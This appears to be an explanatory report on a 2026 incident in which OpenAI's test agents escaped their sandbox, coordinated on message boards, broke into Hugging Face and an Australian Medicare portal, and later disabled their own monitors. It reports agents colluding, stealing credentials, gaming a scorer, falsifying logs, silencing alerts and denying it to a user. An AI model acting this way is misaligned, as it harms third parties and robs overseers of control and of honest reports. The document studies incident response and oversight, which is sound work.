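Around the same time, an internal team observed an agent using the message board and several cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not give the exact date, identify the team, or say whom the team told or whether it tried to stop anything. The team may not have considered it an emergency. When OpenAI explained a different episode, in which agents had been editing a public wiki, it wrote that historically "we have treated misalignment largely as a research question", according to SiliconANGLE. A team with that attitude might have saved its observations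 for a publication instead of calling security.

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one of the runs that produced Internal Model 1. The model had also been rewarded for some tasks that it completed by probing parts of the system it was supposed to leave alone, which would have encouraged it to do so again. The team in May had seen examples of the behaviour, but apparently nobody at OpenAI knew that it was increasing.

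### 27 June: on-call staff let the test continue

A month later, on Saturday 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. The on-call staff correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. They then advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

Their view was understandable because ExploitGym asks a model to hack software, so signs of hacking during the test look like a model following instructions. Security staff who get an alert also usually want to know whether an intruder caused it, and in this case they could rule that out. But the test called for each agent to attack its assigned target. Agents working on separate tasks were not supposed to communicate, so a message board between them was a sign that the isolation had failed.

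The staff also seem to have missed a more serious event the previous day, when agents gained administrator control of the package server. Responders found the evidence only on 5 July, after the server had crashed.

OpenAI says the on-call staff "advised", whereas Sabin writes that they "determined" the test did not need to be stopped. If they only gave advice, someone else made the decision, and OpenAI does not say who. Either way, the test would continue unless someone argued for stopping it.

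### 5 to 7 July: responders repair the server and restart the tests

Heavy use by the agents brought the package server down late on 4 July. The next day, a Sunday, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They took the server offline, saved its contents as evidence and cancelled the agents' passwords. They had a rebuilt server running within about five and a half hours of opening the incident. They also told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the flaw the agents had used.

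The repair was quick and competent, but it dealt with only part of the problem. The rebuild wiped the message board only as a side effect. OpenAI writes that the existence of the board and the significance of the messages were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", although the on-call staff had seen a message board on the same system eight days earlier and the internal team had seen one in May.

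Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Within about a day, agents were on the internet again, and by the afternoon of 8 July they had a new message board. Internal Model 1 had trained during the weeks when the old board existed, and nothing the responders did to the server could change what the model had learned. Gruetzemacher's distinction between containing a system and removing the threat applies here because the responders lifted the containment while the threat remained.

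To anticipate this, somebody had to know both that the agents had built a message board before and that the model now taking the test had been in training at the time. The on-call staff knew about the board, and the researchers who trained the model knew when they had trained it. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart or whether they asked anyone in either group.

### 11 to 21 July: the intrusion and its discovery

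From 11 to 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Apparently nobody at OpenAI noticed, although one agent wrote in its chain of thought, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope". An operator with no knowledge of machine learning could have read that sentence and known that the test had to stop. But no person was reading the agents' chains of thought, and OpenAI's automated chain-of-thought monitors did not cover these tests.

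Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data had been affected. OpenAI doesn't mention anyone asking whether its own agents might be responsible. Staff who knew that agents had been getting out to the internet since May would have had some reason to ask.

OpenAI discovered what its agents were doing partly by luck. By 19 July the agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. This activity, unrelated to the break-in at Hugging Face, set off an alert at 12:03 UTC, which was 5:03 on a Sunday morning at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 10:37 a.m. local time, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime the agents had read 956 stored passwords and other secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool that raised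 the alert.

On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords after its own investigation, which had also found the name of OpenAI's package server. Each company had part of the evidence, and they made the connection the same day they compared it. OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement on 21 July.

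By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything using that family of research models, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. Nobody seems to have had a complete list of where these models were running, even during a company-wide emergency.

This is the whole sequence, counted from the approximate date of the first sighting:

| Date | Event | Who knew what at OpenAI | Days since 26 May |
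|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet | An internal team sees examples of both | 0 |
| 27 June | Security alert | On-call staff link it to a test and see the message board | 32 |
| 5 July | Package server found compromised | Responders know about the break-in; their leaders don't know about the board | 40 |
| 7 July | Tests resume | Unclear who approved this | 42 |
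| 11 July | Intrusion at Hugging Face begins | Apparently nobody | 46 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack | OpenAI asks about its own data a day later | 51 |
| 19 July | Alert that opens the main response | Responders trace it to ExploitGym | 54 |
| 20 July | Matching passwords | Responders connect the two incidents | 55 |
| 21 July | Public admission | Everyone | 56 |

OpenAI thus had about 46 days after the first sighting, and two weeks after the on-call staff's advice, before the intrusion. For the eight days before the alert that opened the main response, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems or had recently been inside them.

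All three alerts came at a weekend, when the person who answers is likely to be whoever is on call and the few researchers who know an unreleased model well are probably at home. The timing may be a coincidence, and OpenAI does not say that it was short of staff.

### Too few people, poor connections or bad judgement

By 6 July, an internal team, the on-call staff and the July responders had each seen part of the problem, though some of these groups may have overlapped. Only a few staff used the main model, and nobody knew that its bad behaviour had been increasing during training, so perhaps too few people knew about the problem. But doubling the number of people on call on 27 June would probably not have changed the advice, since they would all have been looking at the same alert from a test designed to involve hacking.

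The shortage was in monitoring. OpenAI already had automated monitors reading the chain of thought in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but effectively no person or monitor was reading the ExploitGym runs until something set off a security alert. Hiring more experts would not have changed that unless someone had assigned them to read the transcripts.

There is better evidence that OpenAI failed to get information from the people who had it to the people who needed it. On 5 and 6 July, the leaders of the response did not know a fact that their own on-call staff had discovered the week before, and which one message could have told them. The same problem occurred between the two companies. Hugging Face had the name of OpenAI's server in its evidence while OpenAI was asking about its customer data.

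The leaders might not have acted even if they had known. The on-call staff knew about the message board and saw no need to stop the test, which is the main evidence that people misjudged the danger. OpenAI concedes that the wider implications of the board and the internet access "were not yet understood". It was also willing to restart the tests two days after finding that somebody had taken control of a server the tests depended on.

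These two failures probably made each other worse. Someone who thinks a strange observation is harmless has no reason to pass it on, so the next person to see one may not know of any others and has good reason to think it's harmless too. If the on-call staff had learned on 27 June that another team had already caught agents reaching the internet, the alert would have looked like the second sign in a month that the isolation didn't work, and keeping the test running would have been much harder to defend.

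Knowing what the internal team did in May would help to settle how much each failure contributed. If the team told nobody, the main problem was poor communication between groups. If they told a manager who decided it could wait, the problem was judgement, and more communication might have achieved little. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its processes shaped the response.

The best missed chance seems to have been 6 July. Stopping the run on 27 June would have gained some time, but OpenAI might have restarted it a few days later with the same flaws. By 6 July the server had failed, senior people were paying attention, and waiting a few more days to restart would have caused relatively little disruption. Responders would have found the sightings from May and June if they had been required to search a shared log of odd agent behaviour before any restart. Such a log would take almost no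 resources and would not require anyone to understand the model better.

Some allowance for hindsight is fair, because OpenAI must see many strange transcripts and alerts that come to nothing, though outsiders don't know how many. The company writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the post published the same day it writes that they "should have". The stronger wording seems right at least for the forbidden internet access. OpenAI had required the agents in those runs to stay offline, and staff saw them break that rule, so staff didn't need hindsight to know that something had gone wrong.

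### Warnings that reached the executives

Months before the incident, two employees told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to emails seen by The New York Times. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) is a shortened version of the Times article.

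These emails described a general weakness, so they don't show that the executives knew of the message board or the internet access. But that weakness was the one that mattered in July, when nothing was monitoring the agents' reasoning. The employees knew about it and told people who had the authority to fix it. Informing more employees would have helped only if more complaints had changed the executives' minds. OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on problems that people report, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

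OpenAI had paused an internal deployment to build new safeguards after a model got round its restrictions, and the blogger thezvi praised the pause in July. But OpenAI may have been slower to worry about a test, because it expected bad behaviour there and trusted the isolated network to contain it.

It is harder to say whether staff will speak up next time. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, who say it punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says the three mishandled sensitive information, as WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues who aren't sure what they may share, and with whom, could decide it is safer to keep an odd observation to themselves.

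### OpenAI's new response rules

OpenAI announced its new rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted on 18 August 2026, and in two documents published eight days later. Automated monitors must now read the reasoning and actions of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success. For the more capable Astra models, the monitors must cover all tool use. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

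If the monitors detect worrying activity, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, someone has to prove that it is safe to continue a run, whereas on 27 June someone had to argue for stopping it. A responder who does not understand what a model is doing no longer has to work it out before acting. If the three teams disagree, they presumably haven't established that the alert is false, so they should pause the run.

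The June alert came from real agents doing things on the network that nobody had intended. The staff let them continue because they had found an explanation. Under the new rule, an explanation would not be enough to let the agents continue if the alert counted as severe.

On 19 July, 160 minutes passed between the alert and the theft of the 956 secrets, so pausing the tests after 30 minutes would have prevented the theft. But the alert came from a security tool, and the responders first had to work out which test had caused it. OpenAI is therefore also building software that lets responders stop every test of a given kind at once. It wants runs to shut down automatically if nobody answers a page.

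Even a one-hour response, with half an hour for the notification and half for the decision, can be too slow. On 11 July, agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC. Within 26 minutes, by 05:04, they had shared live passwords with other agents. Human responders could have limited the later damage, because the agents needed many more hours to extend their control, but stopping the first theft would have required an earlier warning or an automatic shutdown.

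OpenAI says its present monitoring, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. There was time for this, since agents had been back on the internet for about three days when they first got data out of Hugging Face. But when OpenAI went back over the old transcripts, it used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. They may do worse on an incident OpenAI hasn't already studied. An early page would also have been useless if the people who answered it had made the same judgement as the on-call staff in June, so the value of an earlier warning depends on the pause rule as much as on the monitors.

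OpenAI's plans for authority are less complete. It promises to specify which teams must join the response when a model misbehaves, which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, and who has the authority to pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. The last of these would have been useful on 7 July. In August most of this was still a plan, and OpenAI did not publish which posts would hold this authority, though it could do so without revealing any protected secrets.

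### Agents that switched off the alarms

The new arrangements did poorly in an early test, when two incidents occurred in October. On 3 October an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off safety alerts while doing routine work for a researcher, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Three days later an agent based on GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor while copying code from another project.

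Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, describes two cases. In the first, a researcher had told an agent not to post messages in the company's chat program. The agent at first decided, correctly, that this did not apply to safety alerts, but later changed its mind and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording problems, but the list of people to notify was now empty. In the second case, an agent had clear instructions never to disable the monitor. It loosened them when it handed the job to another agent, and both then took the looser wording as permission to disable it. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

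Neither case got the highest severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and neither run stopped automatically, so the 30-minute rule never applied. Whether it applies depends on the severity rating, which is the same kind of judgement the on-call staff got wrong in June. A low rating might have been reasonable, because both agents were doing ordinary engineering and Zorz reports no attack on anyone. But an agent that turns off its own alarm makes every later incident harder to notice, so there's a good case for giving the top rating whenever an agent does this, whatever it was working on.

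OpenAI also said it had seen several other cases in which an agent that was being monitored launched software with monitoring switched off. Similarly, in July OpenAI was monitoring many of its models' activities but not the tests that led to the intrusion.

In response, OpenAI has updated the automated reviewer that checks its coding agents' actions to block attempts to disable monitoring. It plans to require a documented argument that monitoring is adequate for each type of work, and to automatically shut down any work that doesn't meet this requirement. It admits that it has no satisfying explanation for what the agents did. They may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may have had some tendency to avoid it. The second possibility would be more worrying, because OpenAI had already found that Astra models could evade monitors of their reasoning when instructed to in tests.

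OpenAI published both cases by 20 October, within about two and a half weeks, whereas after the sighting in May the public heard nothing for eight weeks, until after a break-in at another company. That suggests staff now take this kind of behaviour more seriously. But the first October case shows how an agent can undo a company's work on staffing. OpenAI may have had plenty of people ready to respond at any hour, but the agent stopped alerts from reaching any of them by emptying a list. The people on call would have noticed nothing, since there are no alerts on a quiet day either. A simple protection is to have the monitor send a test alert every few hours, from a system the agents can't change, and to have the person on call investigate if it doesn't arrive.

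## What three outside investigators could learn in six days

OpenAI's staff missed the break-in at Hugging Face while it was happening, but the company later let three outsiders study what its agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research. Their 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes what they found and what they still didn't know after each visit, so the case is a useful test of how much a few outsiders can add.

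The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, ten days after the alert that started the company's main response. It allowed them to investigate seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test encouraged them to misbehave. OpenAI had asked for the last question.

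The plan was for a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, which made six days in all. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left on their main message board. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

METR took no payment, but OpenAI let the team use its models for free. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits, mostly to have AI agents read the data. That is about $22,000 a day for each of the three investigators over the six days.

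### How fuller records changed the findings

| Visit | Main evidence | What the investigators could say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message board arrived late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5 to 6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, with more time to study them | More about the agents' reasoning, but little certainty about how sophisticated their cooperation was |
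| 15 to 16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had | A chronology of the agents' large projects, and the discovery that agents had falsified some records |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. Such a search finds what the searcher already expects, so the investigators checked how much it had missed. They took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI looked harder and traced six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

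Before the second visit, the investigators had asked for broader data but said they could go ahead without it if their report described the gap. OpenAI chose to go ahead, saying that assembling everything would take substantial time. Once both sides knew how large the gap was, the company collected every transcript from the test period in which an agent had used the main message board. The investigators repeated their check and this time found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and the probable author of six more. They estimate they ended up with a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

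The same three people did the work throughout, so the improvement can't have come from adding investigators. Some of it came from extra time and practice. But they needed a nearly complete set of transcripts to see who had written and read each message, and so to put the agents' projects in order. In early August they had 30% of the evidence, and a fourth investigator would have been limited to the same material.

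This is also the clearest example of how the outsiders helped OpenAI itself. Its researchers knew far more about the models, but the outsiders' questions about how the transcripts were chosen led the company to measure the gap and fill it.

### What the agents were doing

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in this round of ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and had sent over a thousand messages between them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part.

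The agents organised themselves. One of them sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed part of the work on. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid damaging one another's work, though they still had conflicts and duplicated effort. Some deliberately risked failing their own task to get information for the others. The investigators believe the agents together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

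The agents attacked Hugging Face to find information about an automated scorer they wanted to fool. They had worked out how to produce the answers to the test within hours of setting up the board, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The usual explanation had been that the agents wanted to steal the answers, and Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* admits that its columnist had repeated this ever since the attack.

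The old explanation was partly right. An AI agent classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It judged that around 60 were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and roughly 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

Claims about the agents' motives also call for caution because the evidence comes from the agents' chains of thought. Experiments on its own model had led Anthropic to withdraw an explanation based on the same kind of evidence. Wijk and colleagues could not run such experiments, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted Internal Model 1, which made up about 95% of the agents in the attack. Locking the model away was a sensible way to contain the danger, but it meant that nobody could test the explanation, since OpenAI said its own researchers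 could not use the model either.

The investigation also turned up some easily shared knowledge about hazards. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the way the task demands, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI similarly found in its own report that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among the hardest 22%, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Someone who knew nothing about how the model worked could use this knowledge to remove impossible tasks before a test or watch the agents given them.

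OpenAI could not have relied on the agents to report the problem. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did so. Some decided it was not their task, and others saw no way to do it, though they did not look for one. Giving agents an obvious place to report problems would take little effort, but it probably would not have changed much in July, since almost none of them considered reporting anything.

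Agents also put a lot of effort into falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain entries that an agent deliberately falsified. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, apparently meant to help fool the scorer rather than people, but a more skilful falsification would have been harder to find. This matters because incident responders usually begin by reading the logs. Developers need to keep at least one copy of the logs where agents can't alter it.

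### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data the investigators saw came from 7 July or later. This excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May. It also excluded the week after 13 July, when agents gained full administrator access to a cluster of research computers, according to a passage from OpenAI's report quoted by Platformer. That episode may have been more dangerous, because an agent with such access might be able to interfere with the company's own controls.

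The agreement also ruled out asking how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned remedies as well. The investigators could therefore describe in detail how 1,200 agents shared their discoveries, but could not examine why OpenAI's staff had failed to tell others what they had found. Nobody from outside could ask who approved the restart on 7 July. That question would have been more useful than several of the seven for deciding how many people at a company need to know what.

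OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The company also removed some details of how it trained and used Internal Model 1.

The report marks where OpenAI made important cuts, and it opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This is good practice because readers can see roughly where the gaps are, though they still have to trust the people who saw the missing text.

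### AI agents as readers of evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million each, 1,300 transcripts would contain nearly a billion words, and someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to finish them. The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

These agents searched every transcript for particular kinds of behaviour, often delegating parts of the work to other agents, and picked out passages for the investigators to read. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too much for three people to absorb. The investigators ran 12 searches over the full set of transcripts and did not have time to read much of the output from some of those searches.

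Some of the errors were simple. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified records.

Others were failures of judgement. During the attack, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The Sol agent that summarised this episode did not make the deception clear. When the investigators had another Sol agent review the case, it suggested that the summary might have been too harsh, because the attacking agent had approval from the other agents on the message board. Wijk and colleagues say that Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they worry that this made their picture of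 the agents' conduct too charitable.

Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Using another company's model would reduce the risk that the model doing the analysis sympathises with the agents. OpenAI might not want to send its agents' raw reasoning to a competitor, but it could instead run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers.

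The investigators' AI agents did much better on work that could be checked against a known answer. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators used AI help to estimate it from clock readings that appeared in the transcripts. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times one by one and predicting each from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, although a few estimates were off by hours where clock readings were sparse. OpenAI then supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were right to within a few minutes. Investigators have no similar answer key for judging whether a description was deceptive or which of a thousand pages to read first.

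Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but without AI the investigation would have been impossible in the time available. Both points seem right. AI greatly reduced the number of people needed to read the evidence but did little to reduce the expertise they needed. Someone still had to suspect that the first set of transcripts was incomplete, know which OpenAI researcher to ask about it, and recognise a misleading summary.

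Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but developers are also producing more transcripts for them to read. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find the four incidents described earlier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. No company could hire enough people to read that many, but it can hire people to check a sample of those the models labeled harmless. The Hugging Face investigation makes a strong case for doing so.

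### Needing another invitation

No law required OpenAI to let the investigators in, and it can refuse next time. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

The investigators also praise OpenAI for being very forthcoming, and call the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI earned some of this praise by sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, raising the team's limit on AI use from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and making time for their questions while its own staff were still investigating. But the investigators also had future access to think about, and readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been more critical.

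The investigators tested the data OpenAI gave them and published the unflattering result, so the critics who concluded that nobody should call the report independent are too harsh. But they are right about the arrangement, because a company that chooses the questions, edits the answers and decides whether to invite the investigators again has a great deal of influence, even if it behaves well.

People who test models before release have the same problem. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Some testers complained that they now get days instead of weeks to study a new model. Researchers often share one connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit, which rules out large tests. Chan thinks testers have short deadlines and limited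 access because they depend on the companies. The Hugging Face investigators also had very little time, but they had ample computing resources.

### Bringing outsiders in sooner

METR had already asked for more than OpenAI gave it. In late July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR called on AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents misbehave and to investigate the worst ones in depth. It wanted independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them closely. The researchers would be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, METR would also like developers to remove parts of the training data and see how the model changes. It expects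 a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

At OpenAI the team got the interviews and, by the last visit, nearly complete transcripts. It did not get access to the main model or the training data, which it would have needed to find the cause. Access to unreleased models is a realistic request, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

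One proposal would involve outsiders within the first three days of an incident. The company would first save its logs, record which versions of the model were running, and write down what people had observed separately from how they interpreted it. An independent evaluator would then get secure access to this evidence, with the authority to recommend safeguards or refer the matter to officials who could require them. The argument is that the developer has the best evidence but also the strongest reasons to settle on a convenient story. Anthropic's withdrawn explanation gives this some support, because an outsider might have challenged it before publication.

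The drawback, as in software outages, is that newcomers need briefing from people who are already busy. In the days after the alert of 19 July, three investigators new to the company would have taken up the time of OpenAI's responders by asking how the transcripts were stored. Outsiders can be useful that early only if they already know the company's systems and staff and have signed the agreements.

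For its own four incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR that is much better for finding causes than six days and a fixed list of questions. METR has eight weeks, with an option to extend, and may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with it.

In October the company went further and began giving a METR team what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". The stated aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a frontier company's systems and the company's own. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't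 veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

These terms are a clear improvement on earlier ones. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under an older agreement and saw only the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, although it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only the report can spot a weak argument but can't discover a fact the company left out, whereas someone working in the building might hear about a strange transcript over lunch.

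The public may still learn much less than the evaluators do. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was allowed to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that something is missing. Such secrecy does less harm during an incident, because the evaluator can warn the company's responders privately, than it does afterwards, when other developers need to learn from the mistake.

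Outside access also creates a security risk, since every investigator is another person who could leak information or lose control of an account. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information METR keeps from most of its own staff. At OpenAI, the investigators apparently could not consult the transcripts after leaving the building, which left a few details in their report uncertain. With such precautions, a handful of authorised outsiders seem to add little to the risk from a developer's own staff. Their access is also easier to control than the unauthorised sharing that OpenAI alleges against the employees it dismissed.

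Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access but not its power, because METR works at Anthropic by agreement, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice are expected to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models for systemic risks. There are exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or when a developer has looked for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. These provisions concern testing models, so a developer could satisfy them and still keep outsiders away from the evidence after an incident.

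Tests before release might also have missed this incident, since OpenAI never meant to release Internal Model 1. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a misaligned model can cause harm during training or in internal tests, as OpenAI's did.

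## OpenAI's search for incidents it had missed

Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they had already caused trouble for outsiders during training and internal tests, and the company had missed much of it. After July 2026 it searched its records for other incidents. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, most from May or June, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

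### Reading 50 petabytes

The records fill about 50 petabytes. OpenAI calculates that one person reading without a break would need about 66 million years to get through that much plain English. It is therefore using AI systems to read the records, which takes about 7,000 of Nvidia's recent chips and costs more than $500,000 a day, as Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. The outside investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI in total during their six days at the company.

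According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting, OpenAI is searching the records month by month for runs in which a model accessed and changed a website, or used passwords or other credentials. After a broad search, AI systems review the results three times, and human investigators examine what is left. OpenAI has apparently not said how many investigators are involved, though it has said how many chips it uses.

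The review covers billions of runs, so the filters have to be very accurate to keep the investigators' work manageable. Suppose two billion of the runs are harmless and the filters wrongly keep one in 100,000. Investigators would then have 20,000 false alarms to read, which would take ten people a year at an hour each. If the filters wrongly keep only one in a million, one person could read them all in a year. But a stricter filter also throws away more real incidents, and the outside investigators found that AI readers can be too charitable to the agents they read about. Reading a random sample of the discarded runs would give OpenAI some idea of how much it is still missing.

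A month into the search, OpenAI had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face intrusion, though it expected more cases. OpenAI notifies an organisation if a model got round the organisation's security controls or disrupted its services, and also when it is unsure whether either happened, so 100 notices do not mean 100 break-ins. Not all 19 published cases came from old logs. In one, on 6 October, an AI model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. According to Kobie (2026) in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI warns that the published cases don't show how often its models misbehave.

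### The Medicare portal

Services Australia is the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and publishes statistics about it through an online portal. In June OpenAI asked an internal model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures, tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), and then got into the Medicare portal. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI says the model ran commands there, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own, but did not access individual records.

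Most of the dates come from documents that the Australian government released in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in Australian time:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
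| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and then at least another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI had wanted to finish investigating so that it could send a full account, but now accepts that it should have shared its early findings. Despite the wait, the notice was still unreliable. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company's public account of 28 September says that the model retrieved some. A short warning in mid-August, saying that OpenAI was still investigating, would have been earlier and more accurate.

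OpenAI sent the email to an inbox where members of the public can report security flaws. Services Australia checked it once a day, and nearly 36 hours passed before anyone saw the message. OpenAI's own agent had already used the flaw, so this was more serious than a stranger reporting one they had spotted. The email's wording may have caused a longer delay than the choice of inbox. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff spent the next few days checking that it was real, as they would with any tip-off.

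OpenAI had a faster way to reach the government. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the incident. Altman may not have known about it, which would mean that the people at OpenAI who knew about the breach had not told him before he met the Australian government.

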